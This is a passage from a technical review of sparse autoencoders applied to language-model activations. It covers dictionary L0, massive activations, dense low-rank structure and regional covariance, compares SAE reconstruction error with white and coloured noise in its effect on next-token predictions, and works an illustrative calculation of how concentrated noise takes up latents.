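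In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when an SAE's L0 is too low, meaning too few latents are active, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the loss. In a test with five features, they started an SAE at the true dictionary and set its L0 to 1.8 when the correct value was 2. Training moved the SAE away from there, and latents took on parts of other features that fired together with their own.

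To find the right L0 for real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of latents, which rises when latents mix features. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply once L0 dropped below about 200. The SAEs were also best at detecting known concepts near that value. They note that the method is better at ruling out L0 values that are much too low than at finding the exact optimum.

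The fitted curves for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B come from SAEs with an L0 of about 60. If the right L0 for that layer is also near 200, these SAEs have far too few active latents, and the roughly constant nonlinear FVU might result from the low L0. Engels and colleagues found that nonlinear FVU falls as L0 rises. But more active latents would help an SAE reconstruct almost anything, including a dense component, so this trend alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

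SAEs also succeeded in some noise-free experiments. TopK SAEs found nearly all of the equally common features in the test by Korznikov and colleagues, and the SAEs in *Sparse but Wrong* learned all 50 features when L0 was correct. The error an SAE introduces thus depends heavily on its design and settings, and the size of that error in a synthetic test is weak evidence of its size in Gemma Scope.

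SAEs do miss features in real models. In their paper on medical text, O'Neill and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all of London's boroughs, but an SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of them. The smaller and less predictable errors of O'Neill and colleagues' medical SAEs are also consistent with missed features, but hedging could explain them too. Medical text probably contains fewer features than general text, so an SAE of the same width misses fewer of them and is also less likely to mix them into its other latents.

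## What besides sparse features do real activations contain?

Researchers have found several kinds of structure in real activations that most synthetic data generators leave out: one direction that holds most of the variance, large constant offsets, a dense low-rank component, and variation whose shape depends on the text. Noise is a fair substitute for this structure only if the language model doesn't use it. Researchers usually test this by removing or replacing the structure inside a running model and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token. Much of the structure is signal by this test, although the largest part has almost nothing to do with the meaning of the text.

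### One direction with most of the variance

The first principal component (PC1) of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary most. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models and found that it ranged from 70% in Gemma 2 9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Training creates this imbalance. At layer 6 of Pythia-160M, PC1 holds 92% of the variance, compared with about 4% when the model's weights are random.

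The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. These tokens receive a large share of the model's attention. Delisle and Tan tested whether the model depends on PC1 by replacing PC1's value on every token, first with the average over all tokens and then with the average for that token's position.

| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share without first and special tokens | Rise in loss, overall average | Rise in loss, position average |
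|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 5.87 | 1.86 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 14.9% | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The loss is cross-entropy with natural logarithms, so a rise of 0.80 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls to about 45% of its former value. Removing a random direction raised the loss by at most about 0.01, so PC1 is clearly useful to these models. In GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, though, the position average works as well as the true value, so PC1 provides nothing useful beyond what position already determines. In Qwen, it also matters which tokens have the large values.

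PC1 contains very little information about the text. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers to recognise sentiment, news topic and emotion. Using PC1 alone, they averaged 38–40% accuracy, compared with about 35% for guessing. Removing PC1 from the full activation changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

A Gaussian with a large variance along PC1 would imitate massive activations poorly. In GPT-2, about 1.4% of tokens have them. For such a small group to give PC1 97% of the variance, for example, its tokens must lie about 46 times as far from the average as other tokens typically do. Gaussian noise with the same variance would move every token by about five times that typical distance. Qwen3-8B's activations also fall into two groups. At layer 7, dropping the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths cut PC1's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. The result was identical for cutoffs of 5, 10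 and 20 times the median length, so it seems that no activation had a length between 5 and 20 times the median. A generator could imitate this pattern by occasionally adding a very large spike along one direction.

Such a spike also limits how much white noise the data can contain, because nearly all of that noise must fit into the variance outside PC1. White noise can therefore make up at most about 3.3% of the total variance in GPT-2 and 0.13% in Qwen-2.5-7B. A generator that matched either model's total variance and made 10% of it white noise would add far too much noise. The GPT-2 limit applies only to data that include first tokens, because PC1 no longer dominates without them.

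SAEs can represent PC1, but on massive tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, TopK SAEs used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with it. When Delisle and Tan trained other SAEs on activations without PC1 and added PC1 back to the output, error outside PC1 fell by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the other models. A third of the Qwen SAE's error outside PC1 was thus a side effect of one dense direction, and adding noise to a generator would be the wrong way to imitate that error.

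An SAE's score can depend on how long the pieces of text are. One published SAE for Pythia-160M had an FVU of 2.4% on 128-token pieces and 11.9% on 2,049-token pieces. Its FVU outside PC1 changed much less, from 19.4% to 17.8%. First tokens make up a larger share of short pieces, so PC1 holds more of the variance in them.

### Constant offsets

An offset is a part of the activation that stays the same on every token. Simon and colleagues measure it with the ratio

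γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where μ is the average activation and σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. They calculated γ for 454 combinations of model and layer, after normalising each token's activation. GPT-2 has a γ below 1, while AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, has a γ of about 15.

A large offset can make latents useless before training starts. At that point each latent has a random direction w, and its input is w·μ + w·(x − μ). If the first term is strongly negative, no activation makes the latent fire. If activations vary roughly like a Gaussian, the share of latents that never fire on N samples is

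Φ(−C/γ), with C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 samples, C is about 4.26, so the share is about 0.001% at γ = 1 and 39% at γ = 15. TopK adds competition between latents, and with 64 of 8,192 active the corresponding formula gives about 98% at γ = 15. Simon and colleagues observed 98% in AlphaFold3 at the start of training. Subtracting the average activation reduced this to less than 5%.

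An offset never varies, so it differs from noise and cannot carry information about the input as a feature does. Subtracting the average activation removes it completely, though Simon and colleagues did not test what the models use it for. It also seems to be a minor problem for language models. They trained SAEs without dead latents (latents that never fire) on every language model they tried, while most latents stayed dead in SAEs trained on many protein and vision models.

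Subtracting the average activation does not remove massive activations. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 and the average activation point in almost the same direction, with an absolute cosine similarity of 0.95. Rare massive activations would produce this alignment, because they pull the average towards themselves. Subtracting the average then shifts the activations of all the other tokens slightly in the opposite direction.

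### A dense component of low rank

Many SAEs have some latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, even though SAEs are trained to be sparse. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these dense latents are an artifact of training. They took an SAE from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect, so the density comes from the activations.

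Dense latents often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so each pair represents positive and negative values along one line. Some dense latents track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. At layer 25, a fifth of the dense latents (21) promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter.

The best evidence that the model uses such directions comes from a pair of dense latents that tracks how uncertain the model's next prediction is. When Sun and colleagues removed the variation along the pair's direction, that uncertainty changed much more than when they did the same for randomly chosen latents. The change was smaller when they froze RMSNorm, the step that rescales activations, which suggests that the model uses this direction to adjust its confidence through RMSNorm. Sun and colleagues explain less than half of the dense latents,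 and they suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

Deng and colleagues gave the SAE a separate path for dense structure. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a linear map with no sparsity limit compresses the activation from 2,304 numbers to 24 and expands it again. The SAE has to reconstruct only what this path, called a rank-24 bottleneck, leaves over. They tried the bottleneck with BatchTopK SAEs and with Matryoshka SAEs, whose dictionaries contain smaller dictionaries that must also reconstruct the activation.

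The bottleneck reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. Simple classifiers that use a few latents also became more accurate at the same sparsity. The bottleneck mainly absorbed the top principal components and a few coordinates with unusually large values. Removing what it absorbed from the model's activations multiplied the next-token loss by 7.5, while removing the top 24 principal components, which span almost the same directions, multiplied it by 2.8.

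The factor of 7.5 shows that the model depends on the component, but it is a poor measure of how much information the component holds. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a loss of about 12.5. The damaged model did worse than that unless the intact model's loss was below about 1.7, and the intact model's loss was 3.0 on the text that Delisle and Tan used. Missing information alone would not make a model worse than uniform guessing. The removal probably gave later layers activations unlike any in training, which led the model to assign high probability to wrong tokens. The large gap between two nearly identical subspaces also suggests that the damage depends on details of the removal. Replacing the component with its average for each position, as in the PC1 experiment, would be a gentler test.

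A separate experiment suggests that the dense component contains information about the text. Deng and colleagues classified questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, by topic. Removing the dense component reduced accuracy from 98.7% to chance, while switching off the 2,048 sparse latents most related to topic made almost no difference. A classifier trained with the component present might fail partly because its input has changed, so retraining it without the component would be a more reliable test. Still, this result and the PC1 experiments suggest that, within the dense component, PC1 mainly encodes position and the other directions hold some information about topic.

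White noise confined to a 24-dimensional subspace would imitate this component poorly, because principal components have very unequal variances. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* assumes equal variances in its model of a dense part to simplify the mathematics, and uses this assumption to prove a limit for L1 penalties and for TopK. For example, keeping the 64 largest of 1,000 independent Gaussian values with equal variance preserves only about a third of their energy. If a few directions held most of the variance, as they do in real activations, the same number of latents could preserve much more.

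### Covariance that changes between regions

A single covariance matrix may not be enough, because variation can have a different shape in different parts of activation space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted a mixture of factor analysers, which divides activations into regions and gives each one its own factor analysis. An activation in region k is

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

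where μₖ is the centre of the region, and the other two terms are the factors and the noise of ordinary factor analysis. Each region has its own directions Wₖ, but all regions share one diagonal noise matrix.

They trained 12 such mixtures on layers 6 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama 3.1 8B, with roughly 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and 10 directions in each region. Some regions are narrow and contain, for example, the word "in" in different contexts. Others cover a broad theme such as films, and the activations within them vary by genre. Gemma's regions are mostly narrow when there are many of them, while most of Llama's remain broad even with 32,000.

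An example shows why this would matter for noise. Suppose two regions are equally common and activations have two coordinates. In region A, the first coordinate is pure noise and the second is pure signal. In region B, the roles are reversed. All values have mean zero and variance 1. The pooled covariance of the noise is 0.5·I, so the noise looks white. Within either region, a linear map predicts the noise perfectly by copying one coordinate. A single linear map can't copy the right coordinate in both regions, so its R² is only 50%. Engels and colleagues used a single map for all tokens in their regressions, which would therefore count half of this noise as nonlinear.

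Shafran and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the regions. Moving an activation towards a region's centre usually steered the model's output better than SAE latents did, typically scoring about twice as high. This is good evidence that the centres are signal. The evidence about variation within regions is weaker, because it rests largely on labels that GPT-5-mini gave to the texts at either end of each direction, and readable labels can be misleading.

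Local covariance is not evidence against sparse features either. In SynthSAEBench's hierarchy, the children of "dog" vary only among activations that contain "dog", so a mixture fitted to these noise-free data would probably find different covariance in those activations than in others. Curved features could have the same effect. Ordinary SAEs may still fail to represent such structure, as *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports for hierarchical concepts. Shafran and colleagues built Gaussian variation, ten directions per region, and one noise matrix for all regions into their mixtures, so the fits do not test whether real activations have these properties.

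### What is known about the error's own shape

These findings describe activations, and an SAE may reconstruct some of this structure well. Measurements of the error itself are much rarer. Delisle and Tan provide the variance missing from the earlier comparison of noise models, but only for one direction, PC1. Errors along PC1 make up less than 0.3% of the total squared error, although PC1 holds 70–99.9% of the variance of the activations. Error shaped like the activations would have 70–99.9% of its energy along PC1, while white error would have 0.13% in GPT-2 and 0.03% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The result rules out error shaped like the activations but is compatible with white error. It does not settle the shape in other directions, because training on squared error favors accurate reconstruction along PC1 most strongly.

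Because the SAEs reconstruct PC1 so well, their overall FVU is lower than their FVU in the remaining directions. For Gemma Scope SAEs, with start tokens excluded, FVU outside PC1 was about 1.25 times the overall FVU at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 1.56 times at layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B. Engels and colleagues mainly used the same layer of the 2B model and the neighbouring layer of the 9B model, so their FVU values may understate the error in most directions by a similar factor, although they excluded early tokens.

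In some models, the size of the error depends strongly on the token. The next table gives the mean squared error outside PC1 for Delisle and Tan's TopK SAEs.

| Model | Massive tokens | Their error | Error on ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.4% | 247 | 576 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.9% | 159 | 385 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.9% | 21,004 | 1,167 |

In Qwen, massive tokens are fewer than 2% of tokens but account for about a quarter of this error. The difference between massive and ordinary tokens alone gives the squared error a standard deviation of 175% of its mean, compared with 2.4% for white Gaussian noise in 3,584 dimensions. In GPT-2 and Pythia, massive tokens have smaller errors than ordinary ones, so no single rule linking activation length to error size would fit all three models. Training without PC1 reduced the Qwen error on massive tokens to 2,506, which suggests that most of this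 extreme tail came from the SAE.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) describes a related failure on long activations. In an ordinary SAE, a longer activation produces larger latents even when its direction stays the same. Of one SAE's 64,450 working latents, only 13.4% responded mainly to direction, and the rest mostly tracked length. On long activations, most of the active latents came from this second group, leaving few to represent content. The model's next step doesn't directly use much of that length, because RMSNorm divides it out, but the length still determines how much later additions can change the activation's direction.

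The tails of the error within ordinary tokens are less clear. Simon and colleagues found that their Gaussian formula predicts too many dead latents in some layers, because real activations sometimes take more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. But they measured activations, not the error, and sparse features would give activations heavy tails anyway, because they are usually off and occasionally large. The results of Engels and colleagues also cannot show how the error differs between early and later tokens. No one seems to have measured the error's variance in every direction, separately for massive and ordinary tokens, so any covariance matrix that a generator uses for its noise is a guess.

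## Does the language model react differently to white and structured error?

In GPT-2, white noise disturbs next-token predictions much less than SAE error of the same length. Noise with the covariance of real activations disturbs them about as much as SAE error, although the match varies between layers. Researchers reached this result in 2024, after two misleading comparisons.

### Errors that looked pathological

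In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 with their SAE reconstructions, let the model finish its calculation, and compared the new next-token probabilities with the original ones. The comparison used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) · log( P(t) / Q(t) )

where P(t) is the original probability of token t and Q(t) its probability after the replacement. KL is zero only if all the probabilities stay the same, while the loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. Suppose there are three possible tokens, and a replacement changes their probabilities from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is correct, the loss does not change at all, but KL is 0.42.

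As a control, Gurnee replaced each activation with a random point at the same distance from it as the reconstruction. This amounts to adding white noise whose length matches the SAE error on every token. The SAE errors, which Gurnee called pathological, raised KL and loss about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of only one token, so errors adding up across tokens did not cause it. Gurnee also ruled out shrinkage, using controls that matched the cosine similarity instead of the distance or changed only the activation's length.

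The size of the gap depends on the choice of white noise as the control. For a small error e, KL is approximately

KL ≈ ½ eᵀHe

where the matrix H describes how sensitive the predictions are in each direction. (There is no linear term, because KL has its minimum at e = 0.) If H is the same for all tokens, errors with mean zero and covariance C have an average KL of ½ Tr(HC). As an illustration, suppose the predictions depend on only 77 of 768 dimensions, and equally on each. White noise has a tenth of its energy in those dimensions, so an error of the same length that lies entirely within them has ten times the effect.

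Gurnee's result is still evidence against white error in GPT-2. If the SAE error were white noise, the random points would have had similar error, and both replacements should have had about the same effect, but their effects differed. That gap reflects every direction the predictions depend on, whereas Delisle and Tan measured only PC1.

### A baseline with the right covariance

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) drew artificial activations from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real ones. Moving a real activation towards one of these changed GPT-2's predictions much more than moving it in a white-noise direction. Moving it towards another real activation changed them even more. They took this as a sign that the model is especially sensitive to feature directions, since the difference between two real activations should consist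 of a limited number of features.

They also found that real activations lie on plateaus. When they rotated a real activation towards a random one, KL barely changed for the first 40 degrees, but there was no such plateau around the Gaussian activations. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports similar regions, whose boundaries become sharper with more training and in larger models.

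One possible explanation is that later layers do not respond to feature readings below some threshold, which would protect the model from superposition noise. White noise of length r in 768 dimensions typically changes the reading of any one feature by r/√768, or about 0.04r. An error of length r along a single feature changes that feature's reading by r, so it would cross the threshold at a much smaller r.

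Heimersheim and Mendel's comparison had a flaw, which Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, corrected. Moving a fraction t of the way from an activation x to a target gives

x + t·(target − x) = (1 − t)·x + t·target

so every step also removes part of the original activation. At layer 6 of GPT-2, two real activations are on average 81.59 apart. A step of length 20 towards a target at that distance removes about a quarter of x. An SAE error need not involve such a subtraction, so the comparison is unfair.

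Lee and Heimersheim built their new baseline, the cov-random mixture, as follows:

1. Draw two independent vectors, x₁ and x₂, from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real activations.
2. Take the difference x₁ − x₂ and scale it to length 1.
3. Multiply it by the desired length and add it to the activation.

The mean cancels in the second step, leaving coloured noise whose covariance, before scaling, is twice that of the activations. A second baseline, the real mixture, uses the difference between two real activations other than the one under test.

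They ran these tests on about 2 million tokens, in 16,000 passages of 128 tokens each, with perturbations up to length 101. Both mixtures had less effect than the corresponding directions that subtract x, and the two mixtures hardly differed from each other. The apparent extra sensitivity to real activations had thus come mostly from the subtraction. Heimersheim and Mendel's post now has a note expressing less confidence in that result.

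When Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's experiment, SAE error still had far more effect than white noise, but it no longer looked abnormal compared with the mixtures. At layer 6, SAEs with different L0 values had nearly the same average KL as the cov-random mixture, but at other layers the agreement varied considerably. Even where the averages match, the KL on individual tokens could still differ greatly.

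The new baseline has the covariance of the activations, which may differ from the covariance of the SAE error. If the covariance included first tokens, PC1 would dominate it, and cov-random mixtures would lie almost entirely along PC1, where SAEs make very little error. The close agreement with the real mixture, which mostly compares ordinary tokens, suggests that this did not happen. Noise with the covariance of the SAE error would still be a stricter control, because covariance could not explain any remaining gap.

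### Effects that covariance does not capture

If KL followed the quadratic formula exactly, with the same H for every token, covariance would determine the average effect of any error with mean zero. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether responses are quadratic by rotating activations at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B. They measured how far they had to rotate an activation, along each of two directions and along mixtures of the two, before a late layer changed by a set amount. They then fitted a response that depends on

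w₁|v₁|ᵖ + w₂|v₂|ᵖ

where v₁ and v₂ are the parts of the perturbation along the two directions, and w₁ and w₂ are the sensitivities. At p = 2 the formula is quadratic. Above 2, the model is more sensitive to the pure directions than to their mixtures.

| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between texts that differ in one concept | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
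| Directions optimised for a large effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Average differences between random activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| White noise | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The random differences have the covariance structure of the activations, but they behave like white noise in this test. Covariance alone therefore does not make the model react differently to a direction than to white noise. The result for concept directions also held in five other models.

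The effect is small for pairs of directions. The fitted formula implies that an equal mixture must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a pure direction to have the same effect, which is about 5% longer at p = 2.3. In a toy model with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, so the mixture had to be 12–15% longer. p fell towards 2 as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim turned the directions away from the true features, so imperfect directions may make the effect look too small in real models.

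*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) used a method closer to a synthetic generator, adding up SAE latents to build artificial activations and giving them to the real model. The simplest recipe replaced the active latents of a real activation with random ones but kept their strengths. A second chose replacements that fire about as often as the originals. A third also imitated the cosine similarities between the strongest latent and the others.

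They moved real activations at layer 1 towards each kind of target and recorded where the last layer changed fastest. The next table compares the distribution of these points with that for real targets, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 for a perfect match). The first column of results uses steps of fixed length, and the second uses steps of 1% of the distance to the target. The last row comes from a separate test of SAE reconstructions by Giglemiani and colleagues.

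| Target | Fixed steps | Relative steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with real mean and covariance | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Random latents | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Latents matched for frequency | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Latents matched for frequency and cosine similarity | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| SAE reconstruction of a real activation | 0.02 | 0.11 |

Giglemiani and colleagues conclude from the fixed steps that a real activation is more than a "bag" of latents. The relative steps give weaker support, because with them random latents did slightly better than the most elaborate recipe. The relative steps are arguably the fairer test, since each one removes the same share of the original activation regardless of the target. In both columns, every sum of latents was closer to real activations than the Gaussian was.

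Giglemiani and colleagues got a different ranking in a second test, which started from the artificial activations instead of moving towards them. All the artificial activations had weaker plateaus than real ones. The third recipe did about as well as the Gaussian, and the frequency-matched one did worst. This study covers one layer of GPT-2 and only the last token of each text.

Newer models also respond differently to Gaussian activations than to real ones. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B Gaussian activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Real activations usually grow longer from layer to layer, but the artificial ones shrank at many layers. At the best layer of each model, this growth alone distinguished real from artificial activations with an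 AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997 (the chance that a random real activation scores higher than a random artificial one, where 0.5 is guessing). In later layers, the artificial activations gradually came to grow more like real ones, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction.

These experiments replace the entire activation, so they do not show that a small amount of coloured noise added to a real activation is a poor stand-in for SAE error. Such noise could leave the activation on its plateau.

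### Which parts of the error raise the loss

Engels and colleagues split the SAE's error into a linear part, which a linear map can predict from the activation, and a nonlinear remainder. They added each part separately back to the SAE's reconstruction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and measured how much of the rise in loss caused by the reconstruction this undid. Each part undid roughly as much as its size would suggest, and the linear part perhaps slightly more.

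If either part were noise in directions the model ignores, restoring it would have made no difference. But the result does not show that either part consists of features. A least-squares fit makes the two parts uncorrelated, so under the quadratic formula their average effects add up. Effects proportional to size then mean only that the model is about equally sensitive to both parts per unit of energy.

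Some of the harm is easy to remove. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs in the usual way, then added KL to the training loss for the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the rise in the language model's loss by 20–50%. Small linear adapters gave a similar improvement, but the gains did not add up when the methods were combined, so Karvonen suspects that both correct the same error. SAEs trained from the start to preserve the model's output can remove more of the harm. Lee and Heimersheim found that the errors of such SAEs had little effect up to a length of about 50, after which KL rose sharply.

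The error matters more when researchers explain a model's behaviour with SAEs at many layers. They look for a circuit, a small set of latents and connections that performs a task, and usually keep the SAE errors as extra parts of it. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Marks and colleagues found that removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those in the attention and feed-forward outputs did less damage. The errors may contain information needed for the task, but removing them at many layers could also produce activations that later layers cannot process properly. Training a classifier to find a concept in the error would not show which explanation is right, because the error can contain information that the model never uses.

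Even the total amount of error can be a poor guide to how SAE latents combine to affect behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one place in Gemma 3 1B on three tasks. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was almost uncorrelated (−0.11 to 0.03) with two measures of how badly the latents' individual effects predicted their joint effect on behaviour.

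Zeng, Fu and colleagues (October 2026) reported in *ScopeSAE* an SAE whose error improves the model's predictions. For each token, their method chooses the layer of Llama 3.2 1B whose activation matters most for predicting the next token, and reconstructs the activation there. With 64 active latents, this lowered the loss by 0.20, while a TopK SAE at a fixed layer raised it by 0.10. The improvement remained when they chose the layer using the model's own prediction instead of the correct token.

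Zeng and colleagues then split the error using the prediction gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation most increases the log probability of the correct token. The error's average absolute cosine similarity with this gradient was 0.0103, compared with 0.0176 for random directions. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, almost any error is nearly at right angles to any given direction, so the low value is less remarkable than it sounds. What happened when they restored each part is more informative:

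| Added back to the reconstruction | Change in loss |
|---|---|
| Part of the error along the gradient | −0.111 |
| Part of the error at right angles to it | +0.330 |

The part of the error along the gradient holds only about 0.02% of the error's energy, if the cosines vary like Gaussian values, but its effect is a third as large as that of the rest. However, the split uses the correct answer to choose the direction, which the model cannot do when it makes a prediction.

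An SAE can also lower the loss while changing the model's predictions. Here, the KL from the original predictions was about 4.5 times as high as for the TopK SAE. Zeng and colleagues cut the KL by 80% by training the decoder further to reduce it, but the SAE then raised the loss by 0.07. The error they removed was thus harmless or even harmful for predicting text, but it was part of how this model makes its predictions. None of the fixed-layer SAEs they tested lowered the loss, so the result may not apply to ordinary SAEs.

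### Scores without a downstream model

In a synthetic test, no later layers use the activations, and FVU counts every unit of squared error equally. In the earlier illustration, where predictions depended on 77 of 768 dimensions, white error and error confined to those 77 dimensions could have the same FVU, even though the confined error had ten times the effect. Recovery scores have a similar limitation, because MCC gives the same weight to features a model would depend on and features it would ignore.

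Changing the noise from white to coloured does not solve this problem. A researcher could choose a sensitivity matrix H and score errors by eᵀHe, but H would be another assumption about real models, and the quadratic formula would still not capture the plateaus. A synthetic test can measure how much of the planted signal an SAE recovers under a given noise model, but not whether the remaining error would meaningfully affect a language model's output.

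## How does the noise model change which features seem to be recovered?

If noise lies in a few directions, an SAE can lower its squared error by using some latents to reconstruct the noise, and it then misses some features, mainly rare ones. White noise with the same total variance causes much less of this. It mostly lowers explained variance and makes weak firings harder to detect. This prediction comes from the illustrative calculation below, and no published SAE experiment seems to test it directly.

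### Error removed per latent and per active slot

A feature that fires on 0.1% of inputs with strength 4.5 is similar to the rarer features in SynthSAEBench. A latent that reconstructs it perfectly removes 4.5² ≈ 20 units of squared error whenever the feature fires, but only 0.02 units averaged over all inputs.

Noise with a total variance of 80 in 768 dimensions has about a tenth of the energy of a SynthSAEBench activation. If the noise is white, its variance is 80/768 ≈ 0.10 in every direction. Because latents cannot be negative, a latent that points along one direction can reconstruct the noise only on the half of inputs where the noise is positive in that direction, so it removes 0.05 units of squared error on average. If the noise is instead spread evenly over just ten directions, each has a variance of 8, and a latent along one of them removes 4 units on average, about 200 times as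 much as the latent for the rare feature.

The average is the right measure if the SAE is limited by its total number of latents. An SAE can also be limited by how many latents may fire on one input, in which case the error removed each time a latent fires matters more. The table gives both measures and includes noise latents with a high threshold, which fire only on the 0.1% of inputs where the noise along their direction is largest. For Gaussian noise with variance ν, the mean square of the noise along that direction on those inputs is 11.4ν.

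| What the latent reconstructs | Inputs on which it fires | Error removed per firing | Error removed per input, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare feature | 0.1% | 20 | 0.02 |
| White noise | 50% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| White noise, high threshold | 0.1% | 1.2 | 0.001 |
| Noise in ten directions | 50% | 8 | 4 |
| Noise in ten directions, high threshold | 0.1% | 91 | 0.09 |

White noise is a poor use of an SAE's slots as long as there are features left to reconstruct. A white-noise latent would remove more error on average than a latent for the rare feature (0.05 units against 0.02), but it would take up a slot on half of all inputs and remove only 0.10 units each time, when a missing feature in the same slot could remove 20. If L0 is set too high, the SAE has slots to spare after reconstructing the features, and white noise can then take up latents.

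Noise in ten directions does better than the rare feature on both measures. At the same firing rate, this holds for noise in fewer than about 45 directions. In the earlier illustration with 77 directions, a high-threshold latent would remove about 12 units per firing, less than the feature's 20.

An L1 penalty filters out white noise but not concentrated noise. If the penalty is 2 per unit of latent strength, the best strength is the projection minus 1, or zero if the projection is below 1. White noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 in each direction, so it rarely exceeds 1, and a latent for it reduces the penalised loss by about 0.00001 on average. The rare feature's latent reduces it by 0.012, and a latent for the concentrated noise reduces it by 2.2.

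### How many latents could concentrated noise take up?

Twenty latents, one for each side of each direction, could reconstruct the concentrated noise exactly. They would make up only 0.5% of a 4,096-latent dictionary, but they would use ten slots on every input, and each slot would remove only 8 units on average.

An SAE that is short of slots can do better by using one slot and many latents for the noise. If the latents point in many different directions within the ten-dimensional subspace, one of them usually points close to the noise. With 100 latents in random directions, the best one captures about half of the noise energy, with 300 about 61%, and with 1,000 about 70%. At around 300, each further latent removes about 0.02 units on average, the same as the latent for the rare feature. A second slot for the noise would remove about 19 units, slightly less than a slot used for a feature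 of strength 4.5.

In this example, the SAE would therefore use one slot and about 300 latents (7% of its dictionary) on noise, and would lack about 300 rare features it could otherwise have held. MCC would fall by up to 0.06, because an arbitrary direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with the closest true feature.

Explained variance would rank the case with the worse dictionary higher. Suppose the signal has a variance of 1 in each of the 768 directions. An SAE that reconstructs all of the signal and none of the white noise has an explained variance of 0.91, while the SAE that uses 300 latents on concentrated noise reaches 0.96.

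Training may not find this optimum, but real SAEs sometimes use more latents on a strong direction than they need. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports 38 to 106 latents per dictionary that are partly aligned with PC1, although one well-aligned latent could in principle reconstruct it. These latents made up only about 1% of the working dictionary. However, PC1 is not noise, and a single direction has less room for extra latents than ten directions do.

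When Delisle and Tan pointed one latent along PC1 before training on GPT-2, the median number of partly aligned latents fell from 65 to one. But the FVU outside PC1 rose from 0.149 to 0.165, so removing surplus latents does not necessarily improve the rest of the dictionary.

Concentrated variance can also prevent latents from learning anything. Before training, a latent with random weights w receives an input with variance wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance of the activations. If a few directions hold most of the variance, then on almost every input TopK selects the latents that happen to align with those directions. Simon and colleagues found this in Evo1, a model of genomic sequences. Even after they subtracted the average activation, 73% of latents never fired at the start of training, and TopK still never selected about 58% at the end. The noise in the example above is too weak to have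 this effect, because it would make the input variance differ by only about 4% between latents.

### Detecting a feature through the noise

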